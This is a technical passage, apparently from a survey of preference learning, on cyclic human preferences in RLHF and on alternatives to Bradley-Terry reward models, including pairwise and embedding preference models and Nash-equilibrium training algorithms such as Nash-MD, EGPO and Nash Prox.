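Later work still finds some cycles. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's lottery task and fitted each person's choices with a model in which people compare lotteries one attribute at a time. Many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicted, while many others chose transitively. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around the same paradox as the dice, so that a person who always picks whichever of two lotteries is more likely to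 pay more would choose in a cycle. For some sets of lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations based on random but transitive choice.

In these experiments, the researchers chose gambles that they thought might produce cycles. The results show that cycles are possible, but not how often they occur when people compare chatbot answers.

A single reward function can't match the majority preferences in a cycle, whether the cycle comes from one person's habits or from combining several rankings. The cause of the cycle still affects the choice of remedy, because if people hold different rankings that are each consistent, a mixture of annotator types can represent them with ordinary rewards.

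### How often do groups of labellers form cycles?

Liu and colleagues make the strongest theoretical claim that cycles are common. They assume that each labeller has a strict ranking of all the responses to a prompt and that these rankings are independent random draws. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. With at least three labellers and $n$ responses, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle is then at least $1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. A cycle therefore becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

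Three labellers can rank three responses in 216 ways. In 12 of these, the majority preferences form a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18 if all rankings are equally likely. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one of these groups has a cycle is $1 - (17/18)^{10}$, or about 44%. With 300 responses, it is 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher because other groups of three could also form cycles.

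Liu and colleagues extend the result to rankings in which some responses are more popular than others, provided that the popularity weights stay within fixed limits. These rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, so the population the labellers come from fits the Bradley-Terry formula and has no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. If the weights differ, asking enough labellers would remove the cycles, and a reward function would describe the population exactly.

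Equal weights are different because the population is then evenly split on every pair, so chance decides each majority however many people vote. But few developers would worry about failing to represent a preference between responses that people like equally. A single cycle anywhere among the responses also counts in the theorem, even if it involves only bad responses that a trained policy would never produce.

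Liu and colleagues calculated a much lower figure. If every possible way of dividing a population among the six rankings of three responses is equally likely, about 6% of those divisions produce a cycle. Neither figure was measured from real labels. Actual labellers agree about many responses, which makes cycles less likely, but they may also differ in systematic ways that make particular cycles more likely.

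Measuring how often human labellers' preferences form a cycle would require several labels for each of the three pairs in many groups of three responses, which most reward-model datasets lack. A dataset of rankings can't contain a cycle within any one person's answers. Single answers to each pair are misleading because they can form a cycle by chance. Someone who chooses at random on three pairs produces a cycle 25% of the time, and the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 gave a 13% chance of one even under the Bradley-Terry model. An observed cycle is evidence against a reward function only if it persists when people repeat the comparisons.

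AI judges may give cyclic answers at a different rate from people, so a cycle count from one group can't be used for the other. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, note that language models can give cyclic answers when they judge responses in pairs. Their experiments suggest one possible cause, which is that style sways the judges more when they compare answers directly. They rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then asked four open-weight models to judge again. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the models compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

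In another test, both answers in each pair followed all the instructions equally well. The judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. If style decides some comparisons and substance decides others, the preferences can form a cycle. These percentages measure sensitivity to style, not how often cycles occur.

### A network that reads both responses

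The most direct way to represent a cycle is to give a network the prompt and both responses, and train it to predict which response people prefer. Munos and colleagues did this for summaries. They prompted a language model to act as an expert rater and gave it the original text followed by two summaries. The training uses the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model, but the network outputs one probability for the pair instead of scoring each response separately. It can therefore assign a probability of 5/9 to each of A over B, B over C and C over A without contradiction.

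Munos and colleagues see another advantage in this design, which is that in theory the mix of responses in the training data doesn't affect the model's predictions. Fitted rewards can change with that mix, but a model that takes pairs as input can learn each pair's preference probability separately. In practice, it still needs enough examples to generalise to pairs it hasn't seen.

The first drawback is the extra computation. A reward model can score 500 responses in 500 passes, while comparing every pair takes 124,750. A knockout tournament would need only 499, but if there is a cycle, the winner depends on how the responses are paired. With the three dice, if the first match is A against B, A usually wins and then usually loses to C. If the first match is B against C, the likely overall winner is A.

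Swapping the order of two responses can also change a language model's judgement, because the model processes text from beginning to end. Suppose it gives A a 70% chance of being preferred when A comes first and a 55% chance when A comes second. With each response placed first in turn, the probabilities for A over B (70%) and B over A (45%) add up to 115%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A developer can run both orders and average A's chances, which gives 62.5% here, but that doubles the computation.

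### Giving each response several numbers

Zhang and colleagues propose a model that avoids both drawbacks. It reads each response once, like a reward model, but gives it a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single reward. In the smallest version, response A gets two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and response B gets $b_1$ and $b_2$. The preference score is

$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1,$$

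and the logistic function turns this score into a probability.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The probabilities of A over B and B over A therefore add up to 1, and a response has a 50% chance against itself. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the first number is the response's reward and the second is 1 for every response, because the formula then becomes $r_A \times 1 - 1 \times r_B = r_A - r_B$.

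Other choices produce cycles. Think of each pair of numbers as an arrow on a flat surface. The score is positive when the shorter turn from A's arrow to B's is anticlockwise. Three arrows spaced evenly around a circle therefore each beat the next one. The dice correspond to these positions:

| Die | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 | 0 |
| B | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| C | −0.25 | −0.44 |

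For A against B, the score is $0.51 \times 0.44 - 0 \times (-0.25) \approx 0.22$, which gives a probability of 5/9. The other two comparisons give the same score.

More complicated patterns need more numbers, so a larger version of the model gives each response several pairs, applies the formula to each pair and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ numbers per response are enough to reproduce any set of preference probabilities among $k$ responses, as long as none is exactly 0 or 1. In their experiments, they used between two and eight numbers per response. They also rescaled each response's vector of numbers to length 1 and trained an extra component to weight each pair using only the prompt. Once the network has processed all the responses, comparing them takes only simple arithmetic.

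### Does the embedding model predict preferences better?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the embedding model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They created the cycles by switching criteria between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. This gave four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. With a 2-billion-parameter language model as the base, the embedding model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four, while Bradley-Terry models predicted 50% to 63%.

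Rewards can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three, so no reward model could have scored above 67% on such cycles. The result confirms that the embedding model can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that people have them, because no labeller expressed these preferences. The test comparisons also came from the same dataset as the training comparisons, although Zhang and colleagues say the pairs were different. They give a few further examples to show that cycles can occur without a switch of criteria, but these can't show how often that happens.

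They then trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the embedding size with the best average for each base model.

| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry, 2B | Embedding, 2B | Bradley-Terry, 8B | Embedding, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 67.3 | 79.6 | 88.6 | 93.6 |
| Difficult chat | 63.4 | 75.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
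| Safety | 85.7 | 85.3 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| Reasoning | 83.0 | 88.6 | 96.5 | 95.4 |
| Average | 74.9 | 82.3 | 90.6 | 91.9 |

The advantage fell from 7.4 percentage points with the smaller base model to 1.3 with the larger one. It can't come from representing cycles in the test, because RewardBench pairs one preferred answer with one rejected answer, and separate pairs can't form a loop. Some reward function could therefore score 100%. The embedding model may have learned more from the same training data, or its rescaling may have made training more stable. Either would be useful but wouldn't show that human preferences are cyclic.

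The results were less favourable when Zhang and colleagues used the models to train a policy. They trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with two methods, SPPO and GPO, which both favour responses that beat the policy's other responses. GPT-4-turbo then compared the trained models' responses with reference answers on AlpacaEval 2. The table shows the win rates after the final round, raw and corrected for answer length.

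| Preference model size | Training method | Raw, Bradley-Terry | Raw, embedding | Length-corrected, Bradley-Terry | Length-corrected, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SPPO | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| 2B | GPO | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| 8B | SPPO | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| 8B | GPO | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 |

Policies trained with the embedding model had higher raw win rates in every row, but lower ones after correction for length. The pattern was the same with GPT-4o-mini as a second judge. These policies wrote answers that were 17% to 65% longer on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may reward thorough answers that address several parts of a question. That is possible, but the length-corrected scores provide no evidence that the extra text made the answers better overall.

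A version of GPO that corrects for length during training produced almost identical length-corrected win rates after one round, 45.6% with the embedding model and 45.5% with Bradley-Terry.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The embedding model uses the same numbers to represent both a general ranking and any cycles, so representing one can interfere with representing the other. Suppose three mediocre responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The model can't represent this with only two numbers per response, which make each response an arrow in a plane. The three responses lose to the fourth only if their arrows all lie within the half-circle anticlockwise from its arrow. But arrows within a half-circle have a clear order, so they can't form a cycle.

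Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that this problem doesn't go away with a longer embedding. For any fixed length, there is some cycle that leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary reward to the embedding score:

$$s(A \succ B) = (r_A - r_B) + c(A,B).$$

Here $c(A,B)$ is the skew-symmetric product from the embedding model. Because this product is limited in size, a response with a high enough reward can beat every member of a cycle.

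The design follows a result from game theory that any such set of scores splits into a ranking and a cyclic remainder. Suppose A scores 2 against B, B scores 1 against C and A scores 0 against C. Averaging each option's scores against all three options, including 0 against itself, gives A a reward of 0.67 and B and C a reward of −0.33 each. The differences between these rewards account for a score of 1 for A over B, 0 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The remainder is a pure cycle, with a score of 1 for A over B, B over C and C over A.

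Okahara and colleagues apply the same split in a statistical model, which they use to study dominance among animals. For ten options, the model needs nine reward differences, but the cyclic part can require another 36 numbers. The method therefore pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless there is strong evidence for it in the data, and estimates the uncertainty in each part. A developer could use a similar approach to test whether a preference dataset contains real cycles, if the dataset had enough repeated comparisons.

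Huang and colleagues trained their model on artificial data with three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beat all three. Their model learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy than an embedding model with four numbers per response. An embedding model with only two numbers per response failed to capture the cycle. They then compared the models on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which a model must pick the best of four answers.

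| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Embedding, two numbers | Embedding, four numbers | Hybrid, one reward and two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 55.9 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B | 70.1 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 71.0 |

The embedding model's large lead with the 2B base model doesn't appear on this test, although the base models were the same size and the training data came from the same collection. The hybrid did best, but only by about one point. Huang and colleagues highlight its lead in the category where several answers are equally correct, but that lead is also about one percentage point, and the category's scores suggest that it comes from a single question. In one 8B version of the hybrid, removing a component raised the average by 0.6 points, so it is hard to know how much of a one-point gain comes from the separation.

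The formula cleanly separates the general ranking from the cyclic part only if the embeddings average zero. In one trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), for embeddings of length 1, so the cyclic part had probably absorbed some of the general ranking. Its size therefore can't be used to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

Huang and colleagues got their best policies by giving the ranking extra weight early in training and gradually restoring the cyclic part. With the 2B preference model, this schedule achieved a length-corrected win rate of 44.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 43.0% for the hybrid at fixed weights. Relative to the original model, their formula still weighted the ranking almost four times as heavily as the cyclic part in the third and final round, so the improved policy had trained mostly on ordinary rewards.

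## How can a policy be trained without a reward to maximise?

A general preference model compares responses in pairs, so it can't score one by itself. A developer could measure how often each response beats a fixed opponent, but the best response would then depend on the opponent. Among the three dice that beat one another in a cycle, for example, C is the best choice against A, but A is the best choice against B. Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

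### The preference game

Their game has two policies that answer the same prompt. The payoff to policy $\pi$ against policy $\pi'$ is the average probability that people prefer its response:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

The other policy's payoff is one minus this, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The solution is the policy with the best worst case,

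$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

If both sides use $\pi^*$, neither can do better by changing its policy alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The rules are the same for both sides, so $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every other policy, according to the preference model.

With the dice, a policy that always picks A loses to C five times out of nine. The equilibrium policy picks each die a third of the time. It breaks even against A, B and C, and therefore against any mixture of them.

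The game can disagree with reward maximisation even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0 for A, 2.20 for B and 0.69 for C. The policy must choose A twice as often as B. Under this constraint, the highest average reward is 0.73, which comes from choosing A two thirds of the time and B one third, while always choosing C gives 0.69. But people prefer C to a response from that mixture 50.5% of the time. B's high reward raises the mixture's average a lot, but the game counts only how often a response is preferred. Without the constraint, both methods choose B.

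### Three types of people and three answers

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also reflects a divided population better. Their example has three types of people. Type 1 always prefers B to A, type 2 always prefers A to C, and type 3 always prefers C to B. Each type chooses at random on every other pair.

If the types are equally common, B beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each two thirds of the time. The equilibrium gives each answer a probability of one third. The table shows what happens when the shares shift slightly.

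| Shares of types 1, 2 and 3 | Answer with the highest fitted reward | Equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 35%, 35% | A | 35%, 35%, 30% |
| 33.3% each | All equal | 33.3% each |
| 36%, 32%, 32% | B | 32%, 32%, 36% |

A policy that only maximises reward switches from always answering A to always answering B, while the equilibrium moves by a few percentage points.

The contrast is weaker in practice because developers normally use a KL penalty, and the sudden switch occurs only when the penalty is close to zero. In the first row, A's fitted reward is only 0.07 higher than B's. If the reference policy chooses each answer equally often and the penalty strength $\lambda$ is 0.1, the best policy chooses A 45% of the time, C 32% and B 23%. With $\lambda = 1$, all three are within about two points of each other.

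### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues add the penalty to the game as well. Each policy pays for its own distance from the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, derive an equation for it, which amounts to

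$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi^*)}{\lambda}\right).$$

This is the formula for the best policy in RLHF, with the reward replaced by the response's win rate against $\pi^*$ itself. A win rate can't exceed 1, so a pair on which all labellers agree no longer pushes the policy towards infinite odds, as it can in DPO. With $\lambda = 1$, the odds between two responses change by a factor of at most 2.7, but the limit is much looser for small $\lambda$.

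The equation can't be solved directly, because $\pi^*$ appears on both sides. Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, approaches the solution through repeated updates. With a learning rate $\eta$, each update has three steps:

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, $\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\lambda}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\lambda}$.
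2. Calculate how often each response beats a response from this mixture.
3. Multiply the mixture's probability for each response by $\exp(\eta \times \text{win rate})$ and rescale the results to sum to one.

Suppose people prefer A to B 75% of the time, the reference policy chooses each half the time, and the current policy chooses A 80% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the mixture chooses A 67% of the time. A wins 58% of its comparisons with samples from the mixture and B wins 33%, so the new policy chooses A 72% of the time. The next update lowers this to 67%, and further updates approach the equilibrium of 62%.

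Playing against the current policy alone can go in circles. If the policy mostly picks die A, training favours C, then B, which beats C, and then A again. The average of all the policies along the way may settle at the equilibrium while the latest one keeps moving, but to use that average a developer would have to store every past version of a large model. Nash-MD's latest policy converges by itself. After $T$ updates with a suitable, shrinking learning rate,

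$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_T) \le \frac{8}{\lambda^2 (T+1)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this bound is 0.08 after 10,000 updates. With $\lambda = 0.008$, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiment, it is still 12.5, which is too large to be informative.

The theorem also assumes exact win rates for every possible response, which nobody can calculate for text. The practical version samples one response from the current policy and one from the mixture, then uses the preference model to compute the probability that the first wins. The update makes the first response more likely if that probability is above 50% and less likely if it is below, with an adjustment for the KL penalty. The share of the reference policy in the mixture becomes a separate setting.

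### What happened on summaries

Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on about 93,000 human comparisons, along with a reward model of the same size for an RLHF baseline. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned model and trained for 10,000 steps. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match. The table shows how often it preferred summaries from the policies trained on the game.

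| Reference policy's share of the opponent | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

The best version beat RLHF about 60% of the time, while pure self-play roughly tied with it. Mixing a small amount of the reference policy into the opponent seems to help. But as that amount increases, the win rate falls from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%, and the margin of error from sampling is only about 2 points. Differences between training runs probably explain some of this variation, and selecting the best of several settings tends to overstate its win rate.

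The last row is close to ordinary reward maximisation, where the reward is a response's win rate against the starting model. This policy did worst even against the opponent it was trained to beat. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited errors in the preference model. Another possible reason is that almost any decent summary beats the starting model, so good and excellent summaries have nearly the same win rate.

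Munos and colleagues say that they did not set out to show that either method is superior. The preference model was slightly more accurate than the reward model (about 78% against 76% on test data), so some of the advantage may come from that difference in accuracy. They also didn't tune most of the training settings, and no people compared the final summaries.

### What later algorithms fix

Self-play methods remove the need for a mixture. The two sides of the game are interchangeable, so SPO and SPPO train one policy to play both. According to Zhou and colleagues' comparison of published guarantees, both methods approach the equilibrium only on average over all past policies, and halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many updates. These guarantees cover the game without a KL penalty.

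Zhou and colleagues address the circling with the older extragradient method. Their algorithm, EGPO, takes a trial step against the current policy, returns to where it started, and takes the real step against the trial policy. Looking one step ahead damps the circling. Each update then multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by at most $1-\eta\lambda$, so the policy eventually converges much faster than Nash-MD, whose rate is $1/T$. If the win rates contain random errors, the policy still converges at EGPO's rate, but only to within a distance of the equilibrium that depends on the size of the errors.

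However, the theorem requires a learning rate below about one divided by twice the number of possible responses. With 10 responses and $\lambda = 0.1$, about 150 updates halve the guaranteed distance. With a million responses and the same $\lambda$, halving it takes about 14 million updates, and a language model can write far more than a million different responses.

The practical results are therefore more useful than the rate. Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with 2 billion parameters on prompts about safety. They used the same fixed preference model to provide the training signal and to evaluate the results.

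| Method | Best win rate against the starting model | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77% | – |
| Nash-MD, reimplemented | 73% | 53–56% |
| Nash-MD, original practical version | 55% | 74% |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | 72% | 51–53% |

EGPO performed best, but its lead over magnetic preference optimisation, another equilibrium method, is small for a test on 1,000 pairs of responses. The gap between the two versions of Nash-MD is larger than the gap between EGPO and the better version, so the implementation mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm. Because the training judge was also the final judge, the test measures how well each method optimises a given preference model, not whether people would like the answers. EGPO also needs two steps for every update.

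Zhou and colleagues see signs of non-transitive preferences in these results, because magnetic preference optimisation beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate than Nash-MD against the starting model. However, the starting model lost to both, so there is no Condorcet cycle and a single reward scale could still rank the three policies correctly. The two win rates against the starting model also differed by only about 1 percentage point.

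The theory behind most of these algorithms assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, but changing a neural network's parameters affects many responses at once. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse self-play for a broader class of policies, under assumptions about how their parameters affect the outputs. They prove that the latest policy converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weak penalty, training may be unstable.

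One solution is to add a second penalty, for moving away from a recent version of the policy. Each stage of training is then a more strongly penalised game, which self-play can solve. After each stage, a newer version of the policy replaces that recent version. The target is still the equilibrium of the original game. In the practical algorithm, Nash Prox, the recent version is a running average of the policy's parameters.

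Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 4 billion parameters and used a separate model with 27 billion as the judge. Nash Prox beat an online version of DPO 53.4% of the time and Online IPO 56.3% of the time. Online IPO is essentially self-play without the second penalty, so its loss to Nash Prox suggests that the penalty helps. But online DPO, which is built on the Bradley-Terry model, also beat Online IPO, 52.8% to 47.2%. In this test, aiming for an equilibrium beat online DPO only after the training was stabilised.

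The language-model comparison left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken an estimated 1,000 or so GPU-hours. Nash-MD was slow mainly because sampling from the mixture requires combining two models' probabilities at every token. EGPO's existing code spent much of its time moving data in and out of memory, which better engineering might reduce.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to image generation. It trained two versions of Stable Diffusion with a loss that keeps the new policy close to both the reference policy and the previous one. For each prompt, the generator made eight images, five automatic scorers ranked them, and the loss compared the image with the best average rank to the one with the worst. Training used eight A100 GPUs. With the larger generator, SDXL, the trained model's images beat the original's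 77% to 78% of the time on three sets of prompts, compared with 72% to 75% for online DPO.

These gains are little evidence of how well the method handles cyclic preferences. An average rank puts the eight images in a single order, so the labels within a set couldn't form a cycle. Online DPO is also the special case of Hu and colleagues' method that ignores the previous policy, and both methods use the logistic loss. The improvement therefore comes from the second anchor, as it probably did for Nash Prox. The same five scorers produced the training labels and the final results, so the test doesn't show whether people liked the images more.

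### Is the equilibrium worth aiming for?

Without the KL penalty, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from social choice theory. The rule picks a winner at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average. Liu and colleagues cite work from 2025 that connects maximal lotteries to AI alignment.

One attraction of the rule is that copying an option doesn't change the probabilities of the others. If someone adds a second copy of die C, the equilibrium still gives A and B a third each, and the two copies of C share the remaining third. The ranking from a Bradley-Terry fit can change when the data contain near-copies.

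Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, the equilibrium lottery always chooses the same response exactly when one response beats every other by a majority. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. A cycle among some of the responses doesn't always cause mixing. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the lottery always chooses the fourth.

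They also prove that such a winner becomes rare as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, the probability that one exists falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses. The proof uses the same random rankings as their result on cycles and has the same weakness, since a clear winner in the whole population can disappear when only a few labellers vote.

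Even when a majority winner exists, the equilibrium and reward maximisation can favour different responses. Liu and colleagues prove that both favour the same response if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the KL penalty is negligible. In their example where the two differ, two labellers rank the responses A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. 60% of labellers prefer C to each of the others, so the equilibrium policy always outputs C. But A has the highest average win rate, at 70%, so a fitted reward model scores A highest.

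Liu and colleagues count this in favour of the equilibrium, since C is the majority's choice. One argument for A is that everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five people rank C last. The rankings don't show how much those two dislike C.

A policy guaranteed to win at least half of all comparisons can still have a lower average reward than another policy. Suppose 4.7% of people prefer A to B by a reward gap of 10, and everyone else prefers B by 0.1. B wins 50.03% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always chooses B. If each person's less favoured answer counts as 0, the average reward is 0.47 for A and 0.10 for B. In social choice theory, a rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best available average reward to the one the rule achieves. A reward model fitted to the same labels would also favour B. Choosing at random would give an average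 reward of 0.28, and both methods would stay close to that under a strong enough KL penalty if the reference policy chose A and B equally often.

A mixed equilibrium doesn't represent people in proportion to their numbers either. In the three-type example with shares of 30%, 35% and 35%, type 1's firm preference is for B, yet B gets 35%. Type 3 is larger and favours C, which gets only 30%. The mismatch can be much bigger when people have full rankings:

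| Ranking | Share of people | Equilibrium probability of their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | 60% |
| B, C, A | 35% | 10% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 30% |

In a three-way cycle like this one, each answer's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B gets 10% because C beats A by only 55% to 45%, while A gets 60% because B beats C by 80% to 20%. If the first group grew to 51%, A's probability would be 100% and the other 49% of people would get nothing. The claim that the equilibrium preserves minority preferences holds only when there is no majority winner, and even then it doesn't determine each minority's share of the output.

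Random answers may also be unwelcome. Liu and colleagues argue that variety matters most when a prompt asks for an opinion. If the question has a correct answer and the judges' mistakes create a cycle in the preferences, the equilibrium policy will sometimes give a wrong answer, even though the model could have given the right one every time.

For opinions, randomising spreads satisfaction across people but doesn't necessarily increase the total. With the three equal types, a policy that always answers A satisfies type 2's firm preference and gives a third of people their favourite. The equilibrium gives each person a one-in-three chance of getting their favourite, so the expected number who get it is the same.

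## Which preference models do published training systems use?

Nash learning still appears mostly in research papers. Many developers who published their training recipes in 2025 and 2026 had moved away from the standard Bradley-Terry reward model, but they rarely adopted the replacements described so far. Most instead used language models to judge answers, or trained on tasks where a program can check the answer.

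Human preferences also have a smaller role than they did in InstructGPT. Lambert divides current practice into three parts: instruction training, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or a reference answer determines the reward. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, late in training, the larger model learned by imitating several specialised versions of itself. The version trained mainly on preferences handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second.

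OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the preference losses they use to train their current flagship models, so the published information covers mainly open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters.

### Where Bradley-Terry survives

Bradley-Terry is still the usual choice for scalar reward models, which give each answer a single number. Lambert writes that developers usually train these models for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

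Open-source tools make Bradley-Terry reward models the easiest kind to build. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a class that adds a reward layer to a language model, and the reward trainer in its companion library, TRL, uses the Bradley-Terry loss. TRL added a trainer for Nash-MD in 2024, so developers can also try Nash learning without writing the algorithm themselves.

*WildReward* (2026) lists seven representative reward models, including Skywork-Reward and NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, and describes them as typically trained on large sets of preference pairs. Bradley-Terry needs data in this form, but other losses can also use it.

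Standard DPO also uses the Boltzmann model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes DPO on a dataset of preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with automatic checks (RLVR). *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studied the released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, also lists the stages as instruction training, DPO, then RLVR.

### Margins and extra ratings

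Some developers keep the logistic curve but use information about how strong each preference is. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, subtracted a margin $m$ from the reward gap:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m).$$

In Lambert's example, the chosen answer has a rating of 5 and the rejected one a rating of 2, so the margin is 3. If the current reward gap is 2, the ordinary loss is 0.13 and its slope is 0.12, so training barely changes the rewards. With the margin, the loss is 1.31 and the slope is 0.73, about six times as steep, so training widens the gap more strongly. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing smaller benefits at larger scale. Lambert writes that no modification of the loss has become standard practice.

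The scaled Bradley-Terry loss puts the preference strength $m$ outside the logarithm instead, as $-m\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is equivalent to counting the comparison $m$ times. Suppose one labeller prefers A with strength 3 and two others prefer B with strength 1 each. The ordinary loss fits a reward gap of 0.69 in favour of B, while the scaled loss fits a gap of 0.41 in favour of A. Scaling can therefore change which answer wins when labellers disagree, and it relies on labellers using the rating scale in similar ways.

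Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid the rating scale by asking which of two preferences is stronger. They use the reward gap of the weaker preference as the margin for the stronger one. They tested this with DPO on Llama 3.2 3B, using AI ratings from UltraFeedback to simulate the answers. One version was about 8 percentage points more accurate on held-out preferences than the nearest alternative, and it also beat a version that used the actual rating differences as margins. However, its accuracy rose on weak preferences and fell on strong ones. A version that sampled its comparisons at random did better on RewardBench.

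Another small change is to train the reward model on a second task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained one network to produce both a Bradley-Terry reward and predicted ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The preference pairs came from Skywork and the ratings from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. With 2-billion-parameter models and unfamiliar prompts, the joint network selected better answers than an ordinary reward model. Averaging the scores of two separately trained networks did worse than the ordinary model, because the network that predicted ratings was weak. The joint method doesn't change the assumptions about human choice, since the ratings only help the network learn what makes an answer good.

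### Judges that read both answers

NVIDIA made a larger change in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). Its reward model is a generative judge, a language model that reads the conversation and two responses, reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of each, and writes its scores. The labels include a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response and a ranking score from 1 to 6, where 1 means the first response is far better and 6 means the second is far better.

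NVIDIA trained the judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward that falls as its scores move away from the labels:

$$R = -10\,I - |\hat{s}_1 - s_1| - |\hat{s}_2 - s_2| - |\hat{k} - k|.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the labelled helpfulness scores, $k$ is the labelled ranking score, and the hats mark the judge's predictions. $I$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the labels are 5, 2 and 1, a judge that predicts 4, 2 and 2 gets a reward of −2.

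To train the policy, NVIDIA sampled 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 calls to the judge, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes 16. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, which reduces the effect of order. Its reward, before adjustments for length, is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If two responses tie, the ranking score separates them, so two scores of 4 with a ranking of 3 become 4.5 and 3.5.

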